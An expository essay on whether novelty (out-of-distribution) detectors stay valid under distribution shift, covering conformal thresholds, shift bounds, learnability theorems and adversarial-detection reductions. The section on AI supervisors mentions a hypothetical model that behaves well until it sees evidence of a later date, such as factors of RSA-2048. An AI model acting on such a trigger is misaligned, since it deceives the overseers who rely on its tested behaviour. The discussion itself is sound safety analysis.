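# Does a novelty detector stay valid when the data change?

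## What a novelty detector promises and what the promise assumes

A novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, scores how unfamiliar an input is to a machine learning model and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Most models return an answer for every input, even one unlike anything in their training data. On such inputs, the answer is often wrong and the model's stated confidence is often high. A system with a detector can abstain, which means it withholds the model's answer and passes the flagged input to a person or a simpler fallback. Engineers most want detectors where a wrong answer can injure someone or cost a lot of money, as in medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and factory robots.

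Engineers set the threshold using a calibration set, which consists of familiar examples kept out of training. They score these examples and choose a threshold that only a small share of them, say 5%, would exceed. A theorem justifies this procedure for any model and any score, on the one condition that the familiar inputs arriving in deployment resemble the calibration set. This condition is least secure where a novelty detector is most needed, because people install one when they expect deployment data to change.

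### The detector and its threshold

A novelty detector gives each input x a score s(x), with higher scores for stranger inputs. The system abstains when s(x) is above a threshold t and returns the model's answer otherwise. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) defines an abstaining model similarly, as a function that outputs either a prediction or a rejection symbol, and dates the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. The survey distinguishes two reasons to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous input is of a familiar kind, but the model cannot determine the answer, for instance because two classes overlap. A novel input lies far from the training examples, such as a reading from a broken sensor, a deliberately misleading image, or a situation that nobody thought to record. A novelty detector is usually a separate filter that screens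 inputs before they reach the model, so engineers can add one to any model, even one already in service. The drawback, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, is that a separate filter makes no use of the model's actual mistakes.

Almost any number can serve as the score. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, mostly use a classifier's outputs, so an image scores as strange when the classifier gives no class a strong response. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, study detectors that read a language model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt built to bypass the model's safety training. Their threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the scores on harmless calibration prompts, where α is the error rate the operator will tolerate. If α is 5%, about 95% of those prompts score at or below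 the threshold.

The calibration examples must be separate from the training examples. A score function has usually adapted to its training examples and gives them lower scores than new examples of the same kind, so a threshold set on them would be too low and the detector would flag too many examples.

### What it means for data to stay the same

Data in machine learning are usually assumed to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is drawn separately from one fixed distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often assume this of training, testing and run-time data together, and call it the "closed-world assumption".

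The theorem behind the threshold assumes only that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This is slightly weaker than assuming that they are i.i.d. I.i.d. data are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, for example, even though an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less probable. Exchangeable examples must still all have the same distribution, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) makes clear, so the assumption fails when the distribution changes.

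A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training or calibration data and that of the deployment data. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. In a label shift, the proportions of the answers change but the inputs that go with each answer do not. For example, a clinic may see more influenza in winter, but the cases have the usual symptoms. In a concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. In a semantic shift, classes appear that were not in the training data, such as a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market. A shift is harmful if it raises the system's error or breaks its stated guarantee.

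*COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, treats an input as novel only if it shows semantic shift. It counts a night-time photograph of a known object as familiar because the classifier ought to cope with poor light. What counts as familiar is thus partly the designers' decision, and that decision affects calibration. Under this convention the detector should accept night-time images, but a calibration set collected by day contains none, so a false-alarm rate measured on that set may not hold at night.

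### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose the calibration set holds n familiar examples and a new input arrives. Let k be the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one. The conformal p-value of the new input is

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1).

This is the new score's rank among all n + 1 scores, divided by n + 1; the 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. The system flags the input when p is at most α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) uses this formula, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula with the scoring reversed, so that strange inputs get low scores. If the new input is familiar and exchangeable with the calibration examples, the probability that the system flags it is guaranteed to be at most α.

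The proof pools all n + 1 scores. A member of the pool is called extreme if at most α(n + 1) members, including itself, score at least as high as it does. There can be at most α(n + 1) extreme members, because they all score at least as high as the lowest-scoring extreme member and so are included in its count. Exchangeability makes every ordering of the scores equally probable, so the new input is equally likely to occupy any place in the pool. The chance that it is extreme is therefore at most α(n + 1) / (n + 1), which is α. The new input is extreme exactly when its p is at most α, so the probability that p is at most α is no more than α.

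With n = 99 and α = 5%, the condition (1 + k) / 100 ≤ 0.05 means that the system flags a new input when k, the number of calibration scores at least as high as its own, is at most 4. If there are no ties, a familiar input is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and the top 5 lead to a flag, so the chance of a false alarm is exactly 5%. With fewer than 19 calibration examples, the lowest possible p-value, 1 / (n + 1), is above 5%, so the detector would never flag anything.

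The argument does not depend on the shape of the data or the quality of the score. This generality makes the method attractive, but the guarantee only bounds the flags on familiar inputs and does not limit how many novel inputs the detector misses. A detector whose score is a random number, unrelated to the input, still satisfies the theorem. It flags 5% of familiar inputs and 5% of novel inputs, so it misses 95% of the novelty. Hennhöfer and colleagues state that the score's power to discriminate "is not part of the validity argument". *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which builds an image detector on a learned model of the familiar data, draws the same distinction. Familiar data alone are enough to fix the rate of mistaken flags, and a poorer model of those data leaves that rate unchanged but misses more novelty. Bounding the missed novelty would require a representative sample of future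 novelty, which nobody has.

The 5% is also an average over calibration sets, and an engineer has only one. Bates and colleagues warn that inferences may be systematically invalid for people who happen to work with "unlucky" calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the true rate of mistaken flags for i.i.d. data without ties. For n = 99 and α = 5%, it is Beta(5, 95), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in ten therefore yields a detector that flags more than 8% of familiar inputs, even without a shift. At n = 999 the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. More calibration data reduce this variation but do not correct for a shift.

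*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the guarantee as "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free". *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets an alarm threshold for robots on successful runs and uses the same threshold when test conditions change. It states that the guarantee applies only to successful runs in the original conditions, and it treats performance everywhere else as something to measure.

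### One name for two errors

A detector can flag a familiar input, which is a false alarm, or fail to flag a novel or harmful one, which is a miss. Papers use "false positive rate" for both, so a reader comparing that rate across two papers can easily be comparing opposite errors.

The confusion starts with the choice of the positive class. Bates and colleagues and Tehabsim and colleagues treat a flag as the positive result, so their false positives are false alarms. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats "familiar" as the positive class, so its false positives are misses. Its metric, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of novel images that pass as familiar when the detector accepts 95% of the familiar ones. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and *Fi-ImageNet-1k*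 (2026), an image benchmark, keep this sense. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, cites the 2017 work for a metric of the same name but sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and counts the clean inputs flagged. *What Information Matters?* (2026) and *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026), both on data structured as networks, also count familiar samples taken for novel ones. Guarrera and colleagues call false alarms "false negatives".

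The same score implies substantially different error rates under the two definitions. If a paper reports 20% under the 2017 definition, its detector raises false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs and misses 20% of novel ones. Under the *OOD-RL-Bench* definition, it raises false alarms on 20% of familiar inputs and misses 5% of novel ones. Over 10,000 familiar inputs, that is 500 false alarms under the first definition and 2,000 under the second.

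The terms "false alarm" and "miss" avoid the problem because each refers to the same error whichever class is called positive. A detector's operating point is its false-alarm rate and detection rate at the chosen threshold. Many papers instead report the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can be high even when the operating point is poor. Tehabsim and colleagues found detectors with a high AUROC that caught few attacks of a given type at a strict threshold.

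A false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags, not the share of alerts that are false. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that the people who handle alerts often care more about the second figure. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel and the detector catches 90 of them, a 5% false-alarm rate on the remaining 9,900 adds 495 false alarms, so about 85% of all alerts are false. The theorem still holds in this case, and most alerts are false because novel inputs are rare.

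### Two silent failures

Suppose that the scores of familiar inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the calibration set is large enough to place the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate accurately, at 1.645. If a new camera in deployment then adds a little noise that raises every familiar input's score by 0.5, the false-alarm rate rises to 12.6%, even though the detector's code, threshold and calibration report are unchanged. If the scores rise by 1, the rate is 26%.

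A shift in the other direction is worse in one respect, because it looks like an improvement. If familiar scores fall by 0.5, the false-alarm rate drops to 1.6%, and the people who handle alerts have less to do. But a change that lowers familiar scores may well lower the scores of novel inputs too. Suppose novel scores were centred on 3, with the same spread as familiar scores. If both sets of scores fall by 0.5, the share of novel inputs the detector misses rises from about 9% to about 20%. The guarantee still holds, because the false-alarm rate is below 5%.

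The other failure can occur without a change in any individual input. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% on familiar class A and 9% on familiar class B. A calibration set with equal numbers of each gives an overall rate of 5%, as intended. If deployment traffic is 10% A and 90% B, the rate becomes 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 9% = 8.2%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 1.8%. This is a label shift, because the class proportions have changed while the inputs within each class look the same as before.

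Guarrera and colleagues found this pattern in real classifiers. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, a single threshold produced quite different false-alarm rates across classes. When they simulated many random changes in the class mix, the overall rate spread around its 5% target by about one percentage point in their example. They argue that even one point matters because familiar inputs normally make up most of the traffic. They also worry that an attacker could swamp the system by sending inputs from the class with the most false alarms. They propose a separate threshold for each predicted class. If every class had a 5% false-alarm rate, the mix would no longer affect the overall rate. Separate thresholds would not help with the new camera, though, because it shifts the scores within each class.

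Both failures are silent because an operator normally sees only the total share of flagged inputs. A rise from 5% to 12.6% could mean that familiar scores have risen by 0.5 and nothing novel has arrived, or that the threshold is sound and about 8% of the inputs are novel, all of them caught. These figures are invented, but *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports detectors running at 1.94 times their nominal false-alarm rate.

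### How far the rate can move

There is a general limit on the damage to the false-alarm rate. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never overlap. "The detector flags this input" is one such event. Its probability under the deployment distribution of familiar inputs therefore cannot exceed its probability under the calibration distribution by more than that distance. Hence

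deployed false-alarm rate ≤ α + total variation distance.

Correia and Louizos (2025) derive the bound in this simple form in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a version that does not require independent data. For each calibration example, this version measures how much the joint distribution would change if that example and the new input were swapped, then takes a weighted average of these changes.

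For familiar scores that rise by 0.5, the distance is about 0.20, so the bound on the false-alarm rate is 25%, while the actual rate is 12.6%. In the two-class case, the distance is 0.4 if no input could belong to both classes, so the bound is 45%, while the actual rate is 8.2%. The bound can therefore be very loose, but nobody can tighten it without knowing more about the shift, because some shifts reach it. For example, if a fifth of the traffic is replaced by familiar inputs drawn only from the 5% that the detector already flags, the false-alarm rate becomes 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24%. The distance is then 0.19, so the bound is also 24%.

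The bound is loose partly because raw inputs can differ a lot while their scores hardly differ. Two sets of photographs from different cameras may be easy to tell apart and still produce nearly the same spread of scores. Both *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* and Angelopoulos and colleagues emphasise that only the scores matter, so the distance between score distributions can replace the distance between the data. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound further with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, which is often much smaller than the total variation distance. This distance suits a detector because the only relevant events have the form "the score is above t". For the bell curve that slides by 0.5, however, the two distances are equal, so using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance does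 not tighten the bound.

The distance is usually unknown. Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate without access to the two probability densities, and nobody has a formula for the density of street scenes or of prompts to a chatbot. Working with scores makes the estimation easier, but it still requires a sample of familiar deployment inputs, because those are the inputs the bound concerns. Real traffic mixes familiar and novel inputs without labels, and sorting them is the job of the detector whose threshold is in question. Before launch there is no deployment sample, and any sample taken after launch describes the past. Statistical tests can look for evidence against exchangeability as the data arrive, but finding none does not show that the distance is zero. To know in advance that the distance is small, an engineer would already have to know that deployment will resemble calibration,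 which is the original assumption.

Without a detector, a model's measured accuracy carries over to deployment only if the new inputs resemble the training and test data. A detector's stated false-alarm rate carries over if the familiar inputs among the new ones score like the calibration set, and only then. This assumption is weaker because it places no limits on novel inputs and concerns only one number per input, but it still requires something about the data to stay the same. This leaves open whether abstention removes the i.i.d. assumption or moves it from the model to the threshold.

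## The view that the detector inherits the model's problem

On one view, abstention still relies on the assumption that the data have not changed. Engineers add a detector because they do not trust the model on inputs unlike its training data. But they also use past data to train the detector's score function and set its threshold, so they have no better reason to trust the detector on such inputs. The same would be true of any further detector added to check the first.

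### A detector is one more fitted model

Two score functions can give the same scores on every training and calibration example and different scores on everything else, so past data give no reason to prefer either. The choice between them comes from the training procedure's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some functions, such as smooth or simple ones. A good bias may well produce a score that rises on strange inputs, but the data do not guarantee it.

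Much of the support for this argument comes from work on deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn the probability density of their training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that these densities alone cannot identify the training set or inputs like it, although a low density had seemed an obvious sign of novelty. Models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. The paper's analysis of a simplified version of one popular model implies that this would happen whatever parameter values training produced.

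Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argued that engineers who distrust a predictor on unfamiliar inputs should also distrust a density model built from the same kind of network. They proposed sampling several density models that all fit the training data and flagging the inputs on which these models disagree. This did better than earlier methods on common benchmarks. But it works only if the models disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The training data cannot ensure that they will, because networks with the same architecture and training data may make the same mistake.

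Training the detector on examples of novelty does not solve the problem either. *DOODLER* (2021) points out that any kind of novelty missing from those examples is outside the detector's training distribution. This leaves its designers "back at square one", because the detector then needs a novelty detector of its own.

A detector can also depend on assumptions about the model it protects. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials and found that, on average, the detectors did little better than chance. One detector scored each input by the length of the network's internal representation of it. Its mean AUROC was 0.500, no better than chance, possibly because the length reflects the size of the predicted quantity and has little to do with how familiar the input is. Another technique relied on a pattern of activity typical of classifiers, but these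 networks output a number instead of a class and do not have that pattern.

### The regress

Let P be the distribution of past data and Q the distribution of deployment data. Let E be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, and A₁ the set that the detector accepts. A wrong answer reaches the user when an input is in both sets. Now add a second detector, designed to flag inputs on which the first is unreliable, and let A₂ be the set it accepts. After k detectors, the inputs that still cause an undetected error are

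Uₖ = E ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ.

Each new detector can only shrink this set or leave it as it was. Tests on past data estimate P(Uₖ), the rate of undetected errors under the old distribution. The total variation bound holds for any event, so

Q(Uₖ) ≤ P(Uₖ) + total variation distance between P and Q.

More detectors can reduce the first term on the right but not the second, because the distance between P and Q depends only on the data.

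If Uₖ contains even one input, a deployment distribution Q that always produces that input makes an undetected error certain. So the system is safe under every possible Q only if Uₖ is empty, which means that at least one detector flags each input the model gets wrong. No sample from P can establish this, because it is a claim about all possible inputs. Adding detectors also increases false alarms. Five detectors that each independently flag 5% of familiar inputs together flag about 23% of them.

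Retraining does not end the regress if the detector has to trigger it. Hodge and colleagues describe an arrangement in which detected novelty can trigger retraining of the model and the detector, and an update to the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. A shift that the detector misses triggers none of these.

None of this makes a second detector useless, since it may catch many of the errors that the first one misses. The conclusion concerns guarantees: a guarantee has to rest on some assumption about Q. A short theorem in *GradPCA* (2025) makes the same point for a single detector. Suppose half of the inputs are familiar and half are novel, and the detector flags a share a of the familiar inputs and a share b of the novel ones. Its accuracy is

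½(1 − a) + ½b = ½ + ½(b − a).

For any fixed detector, there is some distribution of novel inputs that it flags no more often than familiar ones, so b is at most a and the accuracy is at most 50%. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method can guarantee better than chance without assumptions about which novel distributions are relevant.

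### What an algorithm can learn from familiar data alone

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which assumptions would be enough. In their setting, a learning algorithm receives n labelled examples drawn i.i.d. from the familiar distribution. In deployment, an unknown share π of the inputs comes from a novel distribution that the algorithm has never sampled. The algorithm must produce a rule that gives familiar inputs their correct class and labels all other inputs "novel".

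A domain is a pair of distributions, one familiar and one novel, and a domain space is the collection of pairs that might occur. Detection is learnable in a domain space if a single algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any available rule could achieve. The algorithm must do this for every domain in the space, at a rate that depends only on the number of training examples, n.

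Overlap between familiar and novel data rules this out. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and novel inputs evenly from 1 to 3, so an input between 1 and 2 could be either. If 10% of inputs are novel, the best rule accepts this middle region and has an error of 5%, since half of the novel inputs get through. If 90% are novel, the best rule flags the region and again has an error of 5%. The training examples are all familiar, so they are the same in both cases and carry no information about π, the share of inputs that are novel. A rule that accepts half of the region has an error of 25% in both cases, 20 points above the best, and every other rule does worse in at least one case. Neither more training data nor exact knowledge of both distributions would help.

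Detection is learnable only if a single rule can come close to the best achievable result on both familiar and novel inputs. In the example, a rule that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs and a rule that flags everything makes none on novel inputs, but no rule achieves both. The space of all possible domains includes overlapping pairs like this one, so Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable there, except in the trivial case where all the available rules accept and flag the same inputs. They prove a similar result for the AUROC, so the difficulty is not only in choosing a threshold.

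Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that an algorithm can sometimes learn the best rule despite the overlap if π is known in advance. Even the best rule makes mistakes, because some inputs could come from either distribution. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) accordingly treats clear separation between familiar and novel data as a prerequisite for detection.

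### Failure without overlap

However, novelty detection may not be learnable even when familiar and novel data do not overlap. Fang and colleagues considered the space of all domains without such overlap. They measured the richness of a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can divide into "accept" and "flag" in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally means that an algorithm can learn. But novelty detection is not learnable in this space if the VC dimension is finite, every input is flagged by at least one rule, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension.

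Allowing a richer set of rules does not solve the problem. Garov and Chaudhuri allowed every rule and let the algorithm draw familiar examples with no fixed limit, provided that it eventually stops. For every such algorithm, there is still a domain without overlap on which its expected error is at least π(1 − π).

The proof compares two situations. In one, familiar inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. In the other, their distribution has a tiny gap, and all novel inputs are at a single point y inside it. If the gap is small enough, the algorithm will almost certainly receive no example that distinguishes the two situations, so it must treat y the same way in both. Let π be the share of inputs that are novel, and let q be the share of the interval that the algorithm's rule accepts on average. Without a gap, the rule flags a share 1 − q of the familiar inputs, so the error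 is at least (1 − π)(1 − q). Because the gap could be anywhere, y could be a point that the rule accepts with probability q or more, and the error would then be at least about πq. As q rises, the first bound falls and the second grows, and they meet at q = 1 − π, where both are π(1 − π).

If 10% of the inputs are novel, this minimum is 9%. A system that never flags anything has an error of 10%, so no algorithm can be guaranteed to do much better than no detector at all. The result also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when learning is possible, since Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample needs only a set of rules with a VC dimension of 1.

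For algorithms that must work with a fixed number of examples, Garov and Chaudhuri prove an even higher minimum error in sufficiently rich domain spaces. Suppose there are 3N possible inputs, of which 2N are familiar and N are novel, and the algorithm sees N examples. At least N familiar inputs remain unseen, and the algorithm cannot tell them from the novel ones. It would flag at least half of the familiar traffic if it flagged everything it had not seen, and miss all the novelty if it accepted everything. The minimum error is the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2, where π is the proportion of inputs that are novel. When π is at most a third, the minimum equals π, which is the error of a system that never flags anything.

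### The conditions that restore learning

Learning becomes possible again when novel inputs can appear only in certain places. The simplest such condition is a known gap, where every novel input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept each input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

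If the familiar data also fit inside a region of known size R, Garov and Chaudhuri can bound the number of examples needed. Their proof divides the region into small cubes and requires a training example in nearly every cube that matters. There are at most (2√n·R/τ)ⁿ cubes, where n is now the number of dimensions. When R is ten times τ, this limit is 800 in two dimensions and about 10¹⁸ in ten. A small colour image has thousands of dimensions, so the method is impractical on raw pixels. It depends on a network that compresses images into far fewer numbers while keeping familiar and novel inputs apart.

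Other conditions are also sufficient. Garov and Chaudhuri show that it is enough for familiar and novel data not to overlap and for the density of either one to vary smoothly, no faster than a known limit. This prevents novel data from concentrating in an invisible gap. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable if the density of the combined data is bounded above and below, some available rule makes no errors, and the set of rules is not too rich. They also show that it is learnable if familiar and novel data do not overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the set of rules is rich enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible 32-by-32 colour images, so this condition does not help in practice.

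Fang and colleagues consider the case where only finitely many familiar distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded. They find that detection is then learnable if and only if, for each familiar distribution, a single rule is close to the best both on familiar inputs and on every kind of novelty that might accompany them. All of these conditions restrict the data that may arrive in deployment, and familiar examples alone cannot confirm that they hold. This supports the view that a detector needs an assumption about future data, although it can be a much weaker one than that the data will not change. For instance, if the gap τ is known, novel inputs can take any form beyond that distance.

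### Tramèr's reduction

The learnability theorems cover novelty of any kind, while a separate result covers adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that a good detector of such inputs can be turned into a good classifier. Many researchers had assumed that detecting them would be easier than classifying them correctly.

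A classifier that can either name a class or reject its input is robust at distance e around a clean input x if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered input within e of x, either gives the correct class or rejects. Tramèr turns such a classifier into one that never rejects. Given an input z, the new classifier searches all points within e/2 of z for one that the original accepts, and returns the class that the original gives to that point. If it finds none, it guesses.

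This classifier is robust at distance e/2. Suppose an attacker has moved x to z, at most e/2 away. The search for an accepted point within e/2 of z must succeed, because x is such a point. If the search finds another accepted point w instead, the triangle inequality implies that w is at most e/2 + e/2 = e from x. The detector is robust at distance e, so it either rejects w or classifies it correctly. Since it accepted w, the class is correct. The new classifier therefore gives the right answer on every altered version of x within e/2, and its error rate under attack is no higher than the detector's.

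The same reasoning appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at e/2 yields a detector robust at e. So if computing time is ignored, letting a classifier reject inputs at most doubles the size of the attack it can withstand.

When the detector is a neural network, the search is an intractable optimisation problem that the classifier would have to solve for every input. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, the standard training method reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set but did much worse on new images. A claim to have built a very robust detector should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to have built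 a classifier robust to attacks of half the size.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the reported results of 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector for CIFAR-10 had a reported robust accuracy of 75% against attacks of size 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another detector reportedly withstood changes to images of handwritten digits, even when the changes were larger than the typical distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the 14 evaluations had used fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors. Where the developers had proved their robustness figures mathematically, the results were consistent with the reduction. For example, a detector with 37% proven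 accuracy at one attack size nearly matched a classifier with 39% at half that size.

When an attacker makes small changes to an input, detecting them is almost as hard as the original task. The proof requires a nearby clean input whose class is the right answer. It does not apply to a photograph of an object from no known class, because the search has no correct class to recover.

### The same worry about AI supervisors

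Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, face the same regress when they use one AI system to supervise another. The supervisor can block a harmful action before it takes effect, but the original problem returns if the supervisor misgeneralizes, that is, if it wrongly applies what it learned in training to a new situation.

In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2020) proposed a way to rely less on how neural networks generalise. To forecast the answers to a new set of questions, people answer a random sample of them, a network learns to predict the people's answers, and the network then answers the rest. The network only handles questions from the distribution it learned from, and the people do the reasoning about new conditions. The commenter ESRogs asked whether this only moved the problem back a step, since the network's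 predictions of human answers also depend on its inductive bias. Christiano replied that the difference is the supply of data, because people can answer as many randomly chosen new questions as the network needs.

Another exchange on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment researchers, concerned whether deployment data are ever i.i.d. with training data. One argument was that they cannot be, because training comes before deployment and a capable model might notice the difference. It could behave well until it saw proof of a later date, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody is known to have factored. No test on a new input can settle whether it comes from the training distribution, because for any training set and any chosen probability, there is a distribution that could have produced the training set and that gives the new input that probability.

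The reply was that the training data need not match deployment. If someone picks deployment cases at random and checks them, the checked and unchecked cases come from the same distribution, whatever the model trained on. Training data that match the test data help the model perform well, but its measured performance is trustworthy only if the test data match deployment. Likewise, a novelty detector's guarantee depends on its calibration set, not its training set. This reply weakens the regress considerably where deployment cases can be checked at random, but a calibration set collected before launch is not a random sample of deployment cases.

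### Replies to the view

The impossibility theorems are about the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri note that their definition of learning lets an adversary choose the domain after seeing the algorithm, which does not happen when researchers test detectors on benchmarks. They suspect that averaging over domains would give more positive results. This is plausible, because a change such as snow on a camera lens is not confined to a gap too small for the training data to reveal. But averaging requires weighting the novelties that might occur, and those weights are an assumption about deployment. Success on image benchmarks is evidence about novelty that resembles those benchmarks, and the near-chance results in *MOOD* are a reason not to extend it to other fields.

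Recognising that an input is unfamiliar can also be easier than giving the right answer for it. A network trained on cats and dogs can't learn the name of a fox from its data, but it may learn enough to detect that a fox is far from both. The detector with a known gap τ shows that this can work without knowing what the novelty will be. How much easier detection is depends on how far the novel data are from the familiar data. Fang and colleagues contrast far novelty, such as textures shown to a model trained on handwritten digits, with near novelty, such as the classes of CIFAR-100 shown to a model trained on CIFAR-10. Their positive results cover the far case under suitable conditions. Fang and colleagues leave open when detection is feasible in the near case, where familiar and novel data may overlap.

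Needless abstention may also be cheap, so an inaccurate detector can still be useful. Suppose a human review costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $10,000. Reviewing an input is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong answer is above 0.05%. If a shift raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 12.6%, the extra reviews on 10,000 familiar inputs cost $3,800, less than a single wrong answer. An engineer in this position can set a low threshold and tolerate considerable drift.

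However, there are limits to how cautious a detector can usefully be. If we assume only that familiar and novel data do not overlap, a detector can rule out misses only by flagging everything except exact copies of its training examples. Many systems could not work that way, and *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* calls a detector unusable in production if its false-alarm rate silently doubles. A lower threshold also helps only if novel inputs tend to score as stranger than familiar ones. For the generative models that gave images of house numbers a higher density than their own training images, lowering the threshold would mostly add false alarms.

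The theorems of Fang and colleagues and of Garov and Chaudhuri also assume that the learning algorithm receives no deployment inputs. A real system does receive them, though without labels. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a batch of these inputs could make detection easier, for instance by showing what share of them is novel.

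## The view that abstention escapes when deployment inputs can be seen

The impossibility theorems for novelty detection concern algorithms that see only familiar data. Another view is that a system that can abstain need not assume that the data stay the same, provided it sees a batch of unlabeled deployment inputs before it answers any of them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved the first general result of this kind in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their algorithm works for any class of functions with a finite VC dimension and any pair of old and new distributions. It makes few undetected errors on the new data and raises few false alarms on the old data, even if the two do not overlap.

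### PQ learning

As before, P is the distribution of past inputs and Q that of deployment inputs. A fixed function f, which belongs to a known class C, gives the correct answer (0 or 1) for every input from either distribution. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs to answer, and it rejects (that is, abstains on) every input outside S. Two probabilities measure the result:

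err(Q) = the chance that an input from Q is in S and h gets it wrong

rej(P) = the chance that an input from P is outside S.

An algorithm PQ-learns the class C if, for every P, every Q and every f in C, err(Q) + rej(P) is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples it needs must grow at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The quantity rej(P) is the false-alarm rate. The definition sets no limit on rej(Q), the share of deployment inputs that the system rejects, because Q may consist entirely of inputs whose answers the training data leave open. There is only a relative limit:

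rej(Q) ≤ rej(P) + total variation distance between P and Q.

This is the earlier total variation bound, applied to all deployment inputs instead of only the familiar ones. With a false-alarm rate of 2% and a distance of 0.1, the system rejects at most 12% of deployment inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also bound the rejections of inputs that have merely become more common. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, rejected inputs that are at most three times as probable under Q as under P make up at most 3% of deployment inputs.

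### Why a detector needs to see the new inputs

Suppose that a classifier gets 0.1% of familiar inputs wrong and a detector catches 99% of these errors. Only one familiar input in 100,000 then leads to an undetected error. But an attacker who finds one such input can send it repeatedly, and the error rate on that traffic is 100%. Any detector that is fixed before deployment has this weakness unless it catches every error. The same thing can happen without an attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans after the arrival of COVID-19. Each new scan might look normal by itself, but a dense cluster of similar scans would be suspicious, and a detector can find that cluster only by examining a batch of scans together.

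Learning an interval on a line shows how the batch helps. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for numbers between a and b and "no" for all others, where a and b are unknown. If the lowest and highest yeses in the training examples are at 40 and 60, and the nearest noes are at 38 and 63, then a is between 38 and 40 and b is between 60 and 63. A system that rejects inputs in these two gaps never makes an error, whatever Q is, and does not need to see any deployment inputs.

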